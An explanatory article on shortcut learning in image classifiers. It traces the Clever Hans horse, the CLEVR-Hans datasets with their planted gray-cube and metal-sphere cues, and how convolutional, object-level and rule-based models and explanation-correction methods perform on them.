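# Shortcut learning in CLEVR-Hans and the failures of pretrained vision-language models

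## What is a shortcut in machine learning, and why study it in rendered scenes?

*Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2020; published at a computer-vision conference in 2021) introduced CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-rendered scenes for studying shortcut learning in machine vision. A model has learned a shortcut when it gets its training images right by using a cue that the task's designers didn't intend as part of the task. CLEVR-Hans deliberately includes such cues in its training images and removes them from its test images. Later work tested the same images on vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from large collections of images and text before they are given a particular task, and found scores near chance. A low score can mean that a model learned the planted cue or that it never found a correct rule. These failures have different causes, but accuracy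 alone doesn't distinguish them.

### Clever Hans

The "Hans" in CLEVR-Hans comes from Clever Hans, a horse owned by a Mr von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin. In 1904 the horse was famous for tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof. He also seemed to read, spell, name musical notes and know the calendar. He answered strangers even when his owner was away, and a commission of thirteen men looked for trickery that September and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled tests on him and published the results in German in 1907.

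Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911, English translation) describes tests that varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. In one series, Hans had to tap the number printed on a card. He was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% when nobody present knew it. In tests with large blinders, he was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Hans was responding to changes in posture. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch his hoof, and he began to tap. When the count reached the number they expected, they jerked their heads up very slightly without knowing it, and he stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals deliberately. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but held his position until the fourteenth tap, Hans answered 14.

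Hans's rule kept working because the person asking the questions at each exhibition knew the answers. Watching more exhibitions of the same kind would not have shown whether Hans was working out the answers himself.

### Shortcuts and confounders

In machine learning, the same problem long had several names, including "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped the cases under one term. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under conditions where the intended rule would still work.

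*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 ordinary photographs. The classifier had excellent test accuracy. But for some horse photographs, heatmaps of the parts of the picture that contributed most to the model's output marked the lower left corner, away from the horse. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, a line of text naming where the photograph came from. Cutting the tag out of a horse picture weakened the prediction "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

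The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines shortcuts formally. Let F be the set of input features, and let R be the subset relevant to solving the task as intended. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside R is spurious, even a perfect one. A shortcut arises when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The definition depends on what people intend, since nothing in the pixels marks a feature as irrelevant. If the task were to sort photographs by source, the source tag would belong to R and the horse would not.

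Spurious correlations have two origins in this scheme. Some exist in the world. Cows, for example, mostly stand on grass, so a model can often identify them by detecting grass. Others come from the way people collected the data, as with the source tag. CLEVR-Hans belongs to the second group, but its makers created the correlation deliberately, for instance by making every large cube in one class gray. Papers on CLEVR-Hans call a planted cue like this a confounder. In causal inference, however, a confounder is a common cause of two variables, and the survey suggests reserving the word for that meaning.

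A model can take the shortcut even when the intended features are also present, partly because training on labelled images supplies only pictures and class names, not the rule that should connect them. Models also tend to learn simpler rules. Geirhos and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor that works. A gray patch may well be easier to learn than a combination of two shapes and two sizes.

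### Why test accuracy can miss a shortcut

The standard way to test a classifier is to split a collection of images at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. This can reveal that a model has merely memorised its training images, but not that it relies on a shortcut, because a random split leaves the shortcut cue equally useful in both parts.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the positions changed, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing, which showed that it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. At least three rules fit the original pictures: shape, position, and the number of white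 pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules give the same answers on test images from the same source, so testing on more of those images cannot show which rule the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, the usual design for images, would not have learned the position rule because it processes every part of a picture in the same way.

Data that differ from a model's training data are *out of distribution*. The rearranged stars and moons differ in one controlled way, which makes them informative. As with Pfungst's blinders, the intended rule still gives the right answer but the shortcut no longer does.

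Heatmaps are another way to look for shortcuts, and they exposed the source tag because the tag and the horse occupy different parts of the picture. Stammer and colleagues show what happens when the shortcut and the object occupy the same pixels. They use ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has its own colour during training and the colours are shuffled or inverted for the test. A plain convolutional network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 23% on the test set, yet the heatmap for a misread zero lay on the zero. The network was using the right pixels but relying on their colour instead of the digit's shape, and nobody could tell this from the heatmap without already knowing how the colours had been assigned.

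### The CLEVR scenes

A researcher has to know a set of photographs unusually well to find a shortcut in it, and nobody has a full list of what distinguishes one set from another. Rendered scenes come with such a list. In *CLEVR*, Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016) produced 100,000 of these scenes and almost a million questions to test systems that answer questions about images. They worried that such systems might get answers right by exploiting biases in the data, as the horse Hans exploited cues from his observers, and the name CLEVR is pronounced "clever" in his honour.

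Each CLEVR scene holds three to ten objects on a plain ground. Each object is a cube, sphere or cylinder, comes in two sizes, two materials (shiny metal or matte rubber) and eight colours, and so belongs to one of 96 possible kinds. A program picks the objects and their positions at random, rejects arrangements in which objects intersect or one completely hides another, slightly shifts the camera and lights, and renders the picture. It also stores a record of everything in the scene. Each question about the scene comes with a small program that computes the right answer from that record, so no human has to label anything.

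Rendered scenes let a researcher change one property and hold the rest fixed. Johnson and colleagues trained models on scenes in which cubes were only gray, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders only red, green, purple or cyan, then tested them on scenes with the two palettes swapped. Spheres had all eight colours throughout. The best model's accuracy on questions about the colour of a cube or cylinder fell from 85% to 51%. All the models did about as well as before on spheres, so a general loss of ability to recognise colours cannot explain the drop. The models had learned to associate colour with shape, an error very close to the kind that CLEVR-Hans was later designed to provoke.

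Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski (2022), in *Measuring CLEVRness*, used the same control to test much stronger models. They trained a second program to move objects around a scene until the model under test changed its answer, and after each move they recomputed the right answer to confirm that it had not changed. One model had 99.7% accuracy on ordinary CLEVR questions. When the program was tuned to batches of ten questions, the model's average accuracy fell to 93.7%, and in the worst batch it fell from 100% to 60%. With batches of a thousand, the average was 98.5%. Such errors are therefore uncommon for the best models, but a search can find them, and the ordinary CLEVR score is little help in predicting where they occur.

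Controlling the scene does not remove every unwanted cue. A baseline tested by Johnson and colleagues saw only the questions, not the pictures, yet scored 60% on yes-or-no questions about whether some object was present, where guessing gives 50%. They suggest that question length is a cue, because longer questions tend to impose more conditions, which makes it more likely that nothing in the scene meets them all.

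Rendered scenes are unrealistic. They contain no people, only minimal backgrounds, and no objects that require knowledge of the world to identify. Johnson and colleagues warned that accuracy on CLEVR is not a goal in itself, since someone could hand-build a system around its few shapes and colours that would be useless on photographs, and they advised using CLEVR alongside other datasets. An experiment on rendered scenes can show that a model takes a certain shortcut when one is available, but it cannot measure how often such shortcuts occur in collections of real images.

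### Three kinds of model

The simplest model in this literature is an image classifier trained from scratch, usually a convolutional network that starts with random settings and turns pixels into one score per class. Training adjusts the settings until the scores match the labels. The network learns everything it can do with a CLEVR-Hans scene from the CLEVR-Hans training images, so a cue planted in those images is likely to end up in its decision rule.

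A second design has two parts. The first turns the picture into a list of objects with the shape, colour, size and material of each, and the second predicts the class from that list. Stammer and colleagues built theirs from two existing components: Slot Attention, which divides the network's encoding of an image into separate "slots" that can each represent one object, and the Set Transformer, which processes a collection of items whose order does not matter. They call the combination neuro-symbolic because a neural network produces symbols that a person can read. This design is useful for research on shortcuts because colour and shape are separate entries, so someone inspecting the model can see which of them affected the prediction. However, the list still includes the gray colour of a cube, and the design does not stop the second part from relying on it.

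Pretrained VLMs have had most of their training before a user applies them to a task. One family follows the design of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs to give matching pairs high similarity scores and mismatched pairs low ones. To classify an image, a user writes a caption for each class and picks the one that scores highest. Models in the other family attach an image network to a language model, which answers in words. A user can show such a model several pictures in one prompt and ask what distinguishes them.

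Scenes with several objects require all of these models to perform *attribute binding*, which means assigning each attribute to the right object. A picture of a red cube and a blue ball contains the same colours and shapes as a picture of a blue cube and a red ball, so a model that detects only which attributes occur somewhere in the image cannot tell the two apart. An object-level description makes the binding explicit because each row of the list belongs to one object. A CLIP-style model compresses the whole picture into a single string of numbers before comparing it with a caption, so those numbers have to preserve the binding.

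Pretraining also changes what a wrong answer can mean. A classifier trained from scratch on CLEVR-Hans has seen thousands of scenes in which the planted cue held. A VLM tested without further training has not, unless its pretraining data included some of those scenes. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025), a survey of tests for such models, describes that data as web-scale and opaque, so this is hard to rule out. But the scenes alone would not teach the cue, which exists only in their pairing with class labels. A VLM would need to have seen those pairings in pretraining or in the examples in its prompt.

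## How does CLEVR-Hans plant a false cue, and do trained classifiers fall for it?

CLEVR-Hans sorts CLEVR scenes into classes according to the objects in them. In CLEVR-Hans3, the version with three classes, a scene belongs to class 1 if it contains a large cube and a large cylinder, whatever their colours and materials. But in every training and validation image of class 1, the large cube is gray. In the test images it can have any colour.

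Class 2 scenes contain a small sphere and a small metal cube. The sphere is metal in all the training and validation images but can be metal or rubber in the test images. Class 3 scenes contain a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere. This class has no planted cue, so its images follow the same rule in training, validation and test.

CLEVR-Hans3 has 9,000 training images, 2,250 validation images and 2,250 test images, divided equally among three classes. The training and validation images form the confounded split, in which the planted cues predict the class, and the test images form the unconfounded split.

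Each scene also contains other objects, up to ten in all. The program that generates the scenes does not let an image satisfy the rules of two classes, but it allows part of one class's rule to appear in another class. For example, a class 3 scene may contain a large gray cube as long as it has no large cylinder.

CLEVR-Hans7 keeps these three classes and adds four. It has 21,000 training, 5,250 validation and 5,250 test images. The rules for the new classes involve counting and position as well as the attributes of single objects.

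| Class in CLEVR-Hans7 | Rule | Planted cue in training and validation | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a large cube and a large cylinder | the large cube is gray | any colour |
| 2 | a small sphere and a small metal cube | the small sphere is metal | metal or rubber |
| 3 | two red objects, with a small cyan one in front of them | the cyan one is always a small cube | any shape and size |
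| 4 | at least five small objects, including a green, a brown and a purple one | none | no change |
| 5 | three spheres in the left half; in 10% of images, also three metal cylinders in the right half | none that changes | no change |
| 6 | three metal cylinders in the right half | none that changes | no change |
| 7 (class 3 of CLEVR-Hans3) | a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | none | no change |

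Stammer and colleagues count four of the seven classes as confounded, but they describe a cue that changes at test time for only three. The fourth must be class 5 or class 6, because they call classes 4 and 7 unconfounded. One in ten class 5 images also satisfies the rule for class 6, although images are otherwise not allowed to fit two classes. This proportion is the same in every split, so the overlap cannot make a model do worse on the test images than on the validation images.

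### Why a mask cannot remove the cue

Most earlier datasets with a planted cue put it in a distinct part of the image. Decoy MNIST, for example, adds a small gray square to one corner of each image of a handwritten digit. In the training images, the square's shade encodes the digit y as 255 − 25y, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). In the test images, the shade is random. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) trained a small network on these images and measured 99.6% accuracy in training and 55% at test. Without the squares, the figures were 98% and 96%.

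Ross and colleagues corrected the network with masks that mark the pixels that should not matter, in this case the corner square. Training then penalises the network to the extent that its output is sensitive to those pixels. The network can still use the digit, which lies outside the mask. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) describes methods in which the mask instead marks the digit and training rewards the network for relying on it.

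A mask can't separate the false cue from the true one in ColorMNIST, the coloured digits from the previous section, because both lie on the digit itself. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) describes one way to build the dataset. Each digit from 0 to 9 has its own average colour, and every training image gets a random shade close to its digit's average. A narrower range of shades makes the cue stronger. Each test image gets a shade close to a randomly chosen one of the ten averages. A mask that steers the network away from the digit's pixels hides the shape along with the colour, and one that steers it towards them changes little because the network already uses them. The network that Stammer and colleagues trained was using the digit's pixels when it scored 100% in training and 23% at test.

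Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, tried the same correction method on both datasets. It raised test accuracy from 60.1% to 97.2% with corner squares, and from 0.2% to 31.0% with coloured digits, where most answers were still wrong. Accuracy on the coloured digits started so low because they inverted the colours for the test, which made the colour cue almost always wrong. They could not mark a region of these images as irrelevant, so they penalised the importance of individual pixels, leaving the network only combinations of pixels to work with.

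CLEVR-Hans has the same difficulty in scenes with many objects. The false cues, the cube's gray colour and the sphere's metal finish, cover the objects themselves. Converting the images to black and white would remove the gray cue, but also the blue and yellow that define class 3. A correction therefore has to specify which attribute of which object to ignore, whereas in Decoy MNIST one instruction to ignore the corners works for all ten digits.

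### The result for an ordinary network

Stammer and colleagues trained a convolutional network on each version of the dataset. They used a shortened ResNet-34, a common design for image classification, and shrank the images to 128 by 128 pixels. They trained the network from five random starting points and reported balanced accuracy, which is accuracy averaged over the classes. On CLEVR-Hans3, the network scored 99.55% on the validation images and 70.34% on the test images. On CLEVR-Hans7, it scored 96.09% on the validation images and 84.50% on the test images.

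A score of 70% may suggest a network that has learned most of the task. A short calculation suggests something else. Suppose that a classifier recognises classes 2 and 3 perfectly but accepts an image as class 1 only if the large cube is gray. CLEVR has eight colours, so about one class 1 test image in eight has a gray cube, and the classifier finds 12.5% of the class. Its balanced accuracy is then

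(12.5% + 100% + 100%) / 3 = 70.8%,

which is within half a point of the measured score.

Other patterns of error could produce the same average, for instance 70% on every class. The confusion matrix, which shows how often images of each class received each label, rules this out. It appears in the technical appendix by Stammer and colleagues:

| True class | Labelled class 1 | Labelled class 2 | Labelled class 3 |
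|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 71% | 16% |
| 2 | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The network correctly identified 12% of class 1 images and nearly all images from the other classes. On the validation images, it must have identified at least 98% of class 1, because its average over the three classes was 99.55%. The planted difference between the two sets of class 1 images is the colour of the cube, and changing it caused the drop.

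The matrix does not break class 1 down by colour, so it does not prove that the 12% were the images with gray cubes, although a different weakness would have to produce the same fraction by coincidence. The figures also do not show what other features the network used. Large gray cubes also occur in classes 2 and 3, and the network rarely classified images from those classes as class 1, so it did not label every scene with a large gray cube as class 1. It may have learned the whole rule, which requires a cube and a cylinder, with the extra condition that the cube be gray.

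### Why colour misled the network and material did not

Class 2 also has a planted cue, the material. A network that relied on it would miss the images with rubber spheres, about half of the class 2 test images. Relying on both this cue and the gray one would lower balanced accuracy to about 54%. The network's actual accuracy on class 2 was 97%, and Stammer and colleagues concluded that the material cue had caused it no difficulty.

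The figure alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the network also put 71% of the class 1 images into class 2. This suggests that it used class 2 as a default for scenes that fit neither of the other classes. A scene with a rubber sphere would then get the right label even if the network had not learned what a class 2 scene should contain. CLEVR-Hans7 is a better check because only 15% of the class 1 images ended up in class 2, so class 2 was no longer the default. The network still classified 88% of the class 2 images correctly, whereas a network that required a metal sphere would have classified about half of them correctly.

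One reason for the difference is that gray is a stronger clue than metal in the training images. In a random scene, about one large cube in eight is gray, so a large cube being gray raises the odds of class 1 roughly eightfold. Half of all small spheres are metal, so a metal finish only doubles the odds of class 2. Material is also harder to see than color, because it shows mainly in a surface's shine and the sphere is a small object in a reduced image. Stammer and colleagues suggest that an ordinary convolutional network may hardly detect it, compared with a model that receives each object's attributes as a list. That model did better on the test images.

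Networks also seem to prefer colour when other cues are equally good. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on pictures of single shapes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the label perfectly. They tested the networks on pictures in which the cues pointed to different labels. For example, if small shapes, triangles and blue shapes had belonged to three different classes in training, a network's label for a small blue triangle would show which cue it had learned.

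All three types of network that Scimeca and colleagues tried relied on colour, with close to 100% of answers following it. For two of the types, a plain feedforward network and a vision transformer, agreement with the other cues was no better than chance. The third, a small ResNet, also made some use of size, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, the networks relied mainly on size. The researchers attribute the order to simplicity: many more parameter settings produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so training is more likely to end at a simple one.

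This fits the CNN's behaviour on CLEVR-Hans3 but doesn't fully explain it. Scimeca and colleagues did not test material. Each of their pictures showed one flat shape on a black background, so any patch of colour identified the class. In a CLEVR scene, the colour gray matters only on a large cube, and up to nine other objects may be gray too.

The network may also have learned to require gray because of how the training images were generated. The code that Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting released with the dataset keeps the class rules in two files, one with the planted cues for the training and validation images and one without them for the test images. If the program also used the file with the cues to check that no scene fitted two classes, it would have kept a large cube and a large cylinder out of the same class 2 or class 3 image only when the cube was gray. A class 2 training image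 could then contain a large red cube and a large cylinder. This is consistent with the description by Stammer and colleagues, who say that a large gray cube and a large cylinder never occur together outside class 1 but don't say this about other colours. A rule that required gray would then fit the training labels better than the intended rule does. Anyone with the scene records could check this by counting such images.

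### Why seven classes weaken the shortcut

The network's test accuracy was 14 points higher on CLEVR-Hans7 than on CLEVR-Hans3, but this comparison exaggerates the improvement because class 1 makes up a third of the CLEVR-Hans3 test set and only a seventh of the CLEVR-Hans7 test set. A classifier that still required a gray cube for class 1 and made no other mistakes would score (12.5% + 6 × 100%) / 7 = 87.5% on CLEVR-Hans7, which is more than the network scored.

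The accuracy on class 1 alone is better evidence. It rose from 12% to 43%, so the network was recognising many scenes in which the large cube was not gray. Its accuracy on each of the other classes was still much higher, between 87% and 99%.

Stammer and colleagues were surprised by this and suggest that the extra classes dilute the cue. A large gray cube can appear by itself in a scene of any class. With seven classes, 18,000 training images fall outside class 1, compared with 6,000 in CLEVR-Hans3, so many more large gray cubes appear without the label "class 1". Gray is then a less reliable sign of class 1, and the network benefits more from learning the shapes and sizes.

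But these extra images only partly contradict the shortcut. A gray cube without a large cylinder shows that gray is not enough for class 1, but only a class 1 image with a cube of another colour could show that gray is unnecessary. The confounded split contains no such image in either version of the dataset, which may be why the shortcut became weaker without disappearing. CLEVR-Hans7 also differs from CLEVR-Hans3 in its total number of training images and its kinds of rule, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra gray cubes.

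The third planted cue had little effect. In class 3 of CLEVR-Hans7, the cyan object is always a small cube during training. Because there are three shapes, a network that required a cube would identify at most about a third of the class's test images, but the trained network identified 87%. Colour is part of the intended rule, so a network that relies on cyan and red is using features that still hold at test time.

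### What the gap between the splits measures

Researchers usually measure shortcut learning on CLEVR-Hans by the drop in accuracy from the validation images, where the planted cues hold, to the test images, where they don't. If accuracy is high on the validation images and falls on the test images, Stammer and colleagues consider it "fair to assume" that the model relies on the cues. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) report the same difference as "shortcut robustness", where a smaller number is better. The model has trained on neither set, so memorisation affects both accuracies about equally, whereas it could explain a gap between training and test accuracy.

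The validation images alone cannot reveal the shortcut. Stammer and colleagues kept the version of each network with the lowest loss on the validation images, where a rule that requires gray does not raise the loss. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examines other datasets whose validation images also contain the false cue. A few training images in those datasets contradict the cue, but a network can memorise them and keep the shortcut. Class 1 of CLEVR-Hans3 has no training images that contradict the cue.

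A high score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which images it comes from, and the names of the splits can mislead. Turan and colleagues report that a ResNet-18 reached 97.87% on a "non-confounded" version of CLEVR-Hans3 and 98.71% on the corresponding version of CLEVR-Hans7. They use "non-confounded" to mean that the training, validation and test images all have the same distribution. *Neural Concept Binder* (2024) describes its own "non-confounded" version, which uses the original validation images as the test set and some of the original training images for validation. The large cubes of class 1 are then gray in all three splits. A network that requires these cubes to be gray can score almost 100% on such a version, so a high score does not show that a network learned the intended rule.

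The gap also can't distinguish a model that guesses on both sets of images from one that has learned the intended rule perfectly. Both have a gap of zero, because the gap only measures the loss of something a model has learned. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* (de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on CLEVR-Hans3 and on a six-class version of CLEVR-Hans7, which omits the class that depends on one object being in front of others. One of the models, OC-NAL, lists the objects in a scene and then learns logical rules from the lists. On the six classes, it scored 15.57% on the validation images and 15.75% on the test images, both close to the 16.7% expected from guessing.

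De Olim Gaul and colleagues take OC-NAL's slightly better performance on the test images than on the validation images as a sign that it learned rules that hold beyond the planted cues. This is a reasonable reading on CLEVR-Hans3, where its score rose from 66.87% to 68.76%, but on the six classes it had not learned a rule that could hold. They point out that OC-NAL could learn from only ten examples per class, which is a more likely explanation for the low score than the planted gray cubes.

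The gap is harder to interpret for weak models. De Olim Gaul and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18, and its gap on CLEVR-Hans3 was 10 points, about a third of the gap that Stammer and colleagues found for their network. But the ResNet-18 was less accurate on both sets of images. Dividing the gap by the model's validation accuracy above chance gives a fairer comparison, because it shows what share of that accuracy the model lost when the cues stopped holding.

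| Model | Dataset | Validation | Test | Gap (points) | Chance | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, Stammer and colleagues | CLEVR-Hans3 | 99.55% | 70.34% | 29.2 | 33.3% | 44% |
| ResNet-18, de Olim Gaul and colleagues | CLEVR-Hans3 | 59.02% | 48.71% | 10.3 | 33.3% | 40% |
| CNN, Stammer and colleagues | CLEVR-Hans7 | 96.09% | 84.50% | 11.6 | 14.3% | 14% |
| ResNet-18, de Olim Gaul and colleagues | six classes of CLEVR-Hans7 | 30.96% | 29.44% | 1.5 | 16.7% | 11% |
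| OC-NAL, de Olim Gaul and colleagues | six classes of CLEVR-Hans7 | 15.57% | 15.75% | −0.2 | 16.7% | undefined |

By this measure, the two networks lost similar shares on each dataset, although their raw gaps differ by a factor of almost three on CLEVR-Hans3 and more than seven on the larger dataset. The share is undefined for OC-NAL because its accuracy was not above chance.

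## Does describing a scene object by object, or correcting the model's explanations, remove the shortcut?

Stammer and colleagues tried two remedies on CLEVR-Hans, replacing the pixels with an object-level description of the scene and correcting the model's explanations during training. These worked best together, but the model probably still relied on the shortcut to some extent. The corrections also came from a simulated user who already knew the class rules.

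### From pixels to a list of objects

The object-level model begins by turning the picture into a list of objects. A convolutional network divides the image into regions and computes a vector of features F for each one. Slot Attention then shares these regions out among ten slots, each of which has its own vector S. The weight of a region for a slot is

softmax over slots of k(F) · q(S) / √D,

where k and q are learned projections and D is the length of the projected vectors. The softmax makes each region's weights add up to 1 across the slots, so the slots compete for regions. Each slot updates its vector from the regions it has won, and after three rounds a slot ideally represents a single object. A small network then predicts the object's shape, colour, size, material and position from the slot.

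Stammer and colleagues trained this part on the original CLEVR scenes, using the true attributes of every object as labels. So, unlike the ordinary network, it could recognise gray objects and cubes before any training on CLEVR-Hans.

The Set Transformer then predicts the class from the list, in which each object is a row of numbers. For example, the row for a large gray cube has a 1 under "large", "gray" and "cube". The network uses attention to relate the rows to one another, pools them into one vector and computes a score for each class.

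To find out which entries affected a prediction, Stammer and colleagues used Integrated Gradients. This method starts from a baseline, here a list of zeros, and moves in a straight line to the actual list z. Along the way it adds up how strongly the class score g responds to each entry. The importance of entry j is

(z_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂g(b + α(z − b)) / ∂z_j dα,

where b is the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1. Suppose that the score were just the product of the entries "large", "gray" and "cube". The method would then give each of them an importance of 1/3. If gray did not affect the score, its importance would be zero and the other two would get 1/2 each. A heatmap would mark the same cube in both cases.

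### The list still contains the false cue

Without correction, the object-level model scored 98.55% on the confounded validation images of CLEVR-Hans3 and 81.71% on the unconfounded test images, where the ordinary network scored 70.34%. By the measure from the previous section, the object-level model lost 26% of its above-chance accuracy when the cues no longer held, while the ordinary network lost 44%.

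Most of the lost accuracy was in class 1, where test accuracy was 52.98%. The two averages imply that the model classified about 96% of the other classes correctly. A classifier that required a gray cube would identify only 12.5% of the class 1 test images, so this model must have identified many with cubes of other colours. If it identified every image with a gray cube, it also identified about 46% of the others. Class 1 accuracy varied a lot between the five training runs, with a standard deviation of almost 10 points.

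The list may have helped by making features such as material easier to use, but the comparison doesn't separate this from the benefit of extra training on labelled CLEVR scenes. Either way, a list makes "gray" as easy to use as "cube", since both are single entries.

### Correcting explanations

In explanatory interactive learning (XIL), a person reviews a model's prediction and explanation and can correct either one. They correct a heatmap with a mask over the image, and an object-level explanation with a table that marks attributes as relevant or irrelevant. The table can apply to one image, a class or the whole dataset, so the person doesn't have to correct thousands of images one by one.

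Training then adds a penalty for explanations that disagree with the corrections. Stammer and colleagues write the penalty in a form that covers both kinds:

λ Σ r(Aᵛ, eᵛ) + (1 − λ) Σ r(Aˢ, eˢ).

Here e is the model's explanation, A is the user's correction, r measures the disagreement between them, and the sums run over the training images. The superscripts v and s stand for visual and symbolic, and λ sets the balance between the two. In the experiments, the ordinary network received corrections only to its heatmaps, and the object-level model received corrections only to its attributes.

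When the user marks what the model should rely on, the disagreement is a squared difference:

weight × (1/N) Σᵢ Σ_d (A_id − e_id)²,

where N is the number of images, i is an image and d is a position in its explanation. A relevant entry has A = 1, so the penalty pushes its importance towards 1 and the importance of the other entries towards 0. The full training objective is this penalty plus the usual classification loss.

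Stammer and colleagues supplied the ordinary network with masks of the objects that mattered in each training image, and the object-level model with the attributes in the true class rules. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Model | Correction | CLEVR-Hans3 validation | CLEVR-Hans3 test | CLEVR-Hans7 validation | CLEVR-Hans7 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | none | 99.55% | 70.34% | 96.09% | 84.50% |
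| Ordinary network | heatmaps | 99.69% | 70.77% | 96.08% | 89.26% |
| Object-level model | none | 98.55% | 81.71% | 96.88% | 90.97% |
| Object-level model | attributes | 100.00% | 91.31% | 98.76% | 94.96% |

Correcting the heatmaps hardly changed the test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3. The network's heatmaps became more focused on the relevant objects, but the gray cube is one of those objects, and a mask over it cannot stop the network from using its colour. The masks helped more on CLEVR-Hans7, where test accuracy rose by almost 5 points, possibly because they helped the network find the right objects for the more complicated rules.

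Correcting the attributes raised the test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3 by almost 10 points. Part of this gain could come from the learning rate, because Stammer and colleagues also started the corrected training with a rate ten times higher.

The explanations also improved on CLEVR-Hans3, where their average error relative to the true rules fell by 73%. This is weaker evidence than the test accuracy, since the penalty trains the model to reduce almost exactly this error. On CLEVR-Hans7, the error fell by 54% overall, but only by 29% in classes 3 and 5. Both classes require counting objects of a particular kind, and Stammer and colleagues suspect that the Set Transformer counts poorly. But class 4 requires at least five small objects, and its error fell by 73%, so poor counting may not fully explain the smaller improvement in classes 3 and 5.

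The corrected model still made errors on almost 9% of the CLEVR-Hans3 test images. When Stammer and colleagues gave the classifier the true object lists instead of the output of Slot Attention, its test accuracy was nearly perfect. The remaining errors therefore depend on mistakes in the lists. Yet the model scored 100% on the validation images, whose lists came from the same module. One explanation is that the model still used the planted cues as a backup. If Slot Attention gets the size of a cube wrong, the model can still use the colour gray to identify class 1 on a validation image, but on a test image the cube is usually another colour.

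### A single rule: ignore gray

Stammer and colleagues also tested a much simpler correction, that gray should never affect the prediction for any image. This kind of feedback marks what the model should *not* use, so they took a different penalty from Stammer and colleagues' main experiment, the one that Ross and colleagues had designed for masks:

weight × Σᵢ Σ_d (A_id × ∂/∂z_id Σ_k log y_ik)².

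Here A is 1 for the entries the model should ignore, and y_ik is the predicted probability of class k for image i. The derivative measures how much a small change in an entry would affect the predictions. The penalty is therefore zero if a small change to "gray" has no effect, and the other entries are not penalized.

The rule weakened the gray shortcut, raising accuracy on class 1 from 52.98% to 83.50%, but accuracy over all three classes rose only from 81.71% to 83.26%. Stammer and colleagues call the overall benefit minor. Average accuracy on classes 2 and 3 must therefore have fallen, from about 96% to about 83%. The classifier may have begun to assign scenes from those classes to class 1, or the penalty may have disturbed other parts of what it had learned. The overall improvement was also smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 6.46 points.

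In all of these experiments, Stammer and colleagues simulated the user with a program that had full knowledge of the task and always supplied the correct rules or regions. A real user would first have to notice that gray was influencing the predictions and then decide that it shouldn't. The attribute explanations could help the user notice, because they show "gray" as a separate entry, but to decide, the user has to know what the class is supposed to mean. The results therefore show how much correct feedback can help, but not how often people would give it.

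### Supplying the rules in advance

A user who can write down the true class rules could program them directly and skip training on class labels. Shindo, Dhami and Kersting (2021) did this in *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* with a system called NSFR. It uses the same Slot Attention design and CLEVR training as the earlier model, but replaces the Set Transformer with logical rules.

NSFR first converts the object list into facts with probabilities, such as "object 1 is a cube". It then checks each rule against every possible choice of objects. For class 1, it looks for one object that is large and a cube and another that is large and a cylinder. For a given pair of objects, it multiplies the probabilities of the facts that the rule needs. If each of these four facts has a probability of 0.9, the result is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. To combine the results x for all possible pairs, it uses a smooth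 version of "or",

γ log Σ exp(x/γ),

and scales the result down if it exceeds 1. With a small γ, this is close to the highest value of x, so one pair that clearly fits is enough. The colour of the cube never enters the calculation.

NSFR scored 98.18% on the validation images of CLEVR-Hans3 and 98.40% on the test images. The scores were nearly equal because the system had not learned its class rules from the confounded images. Shindo and colleagues describe it as robust to confounded data if the rules are available as a logic program. CLEVR-Hans, however, was designed to test whether a model can learn the right rule from misleading examples. A system that is given the rules doesn't face that problem, so its score mainly measures how well it recognises objects.

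With the right rules, NSFR lost less than 2 points on the test images to mistakes in recognising objects. The corrected object-level model lost almost 9 points with the same kind of perception module, so its rule was probably still not quite the intended one. However, the two systems also differ in that NSFR keeps the probabilities of the attributes, whereas the corrected model rounds most of them to 0 or 1.

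On CLEVR-Hans7, NSFR scored 93.60% on the validation images and 92.19% on the test images, slightly below the corrected object-level model. The rules for this dataset involve more objects, and some involve positions, for which Shindo and colleagues trained separate detectors of "left", "right" and "in front of". Each extra condition adds a chance that a recognition error will change the result, and fixed rules can't adjust for common errors as a trained classifier can.

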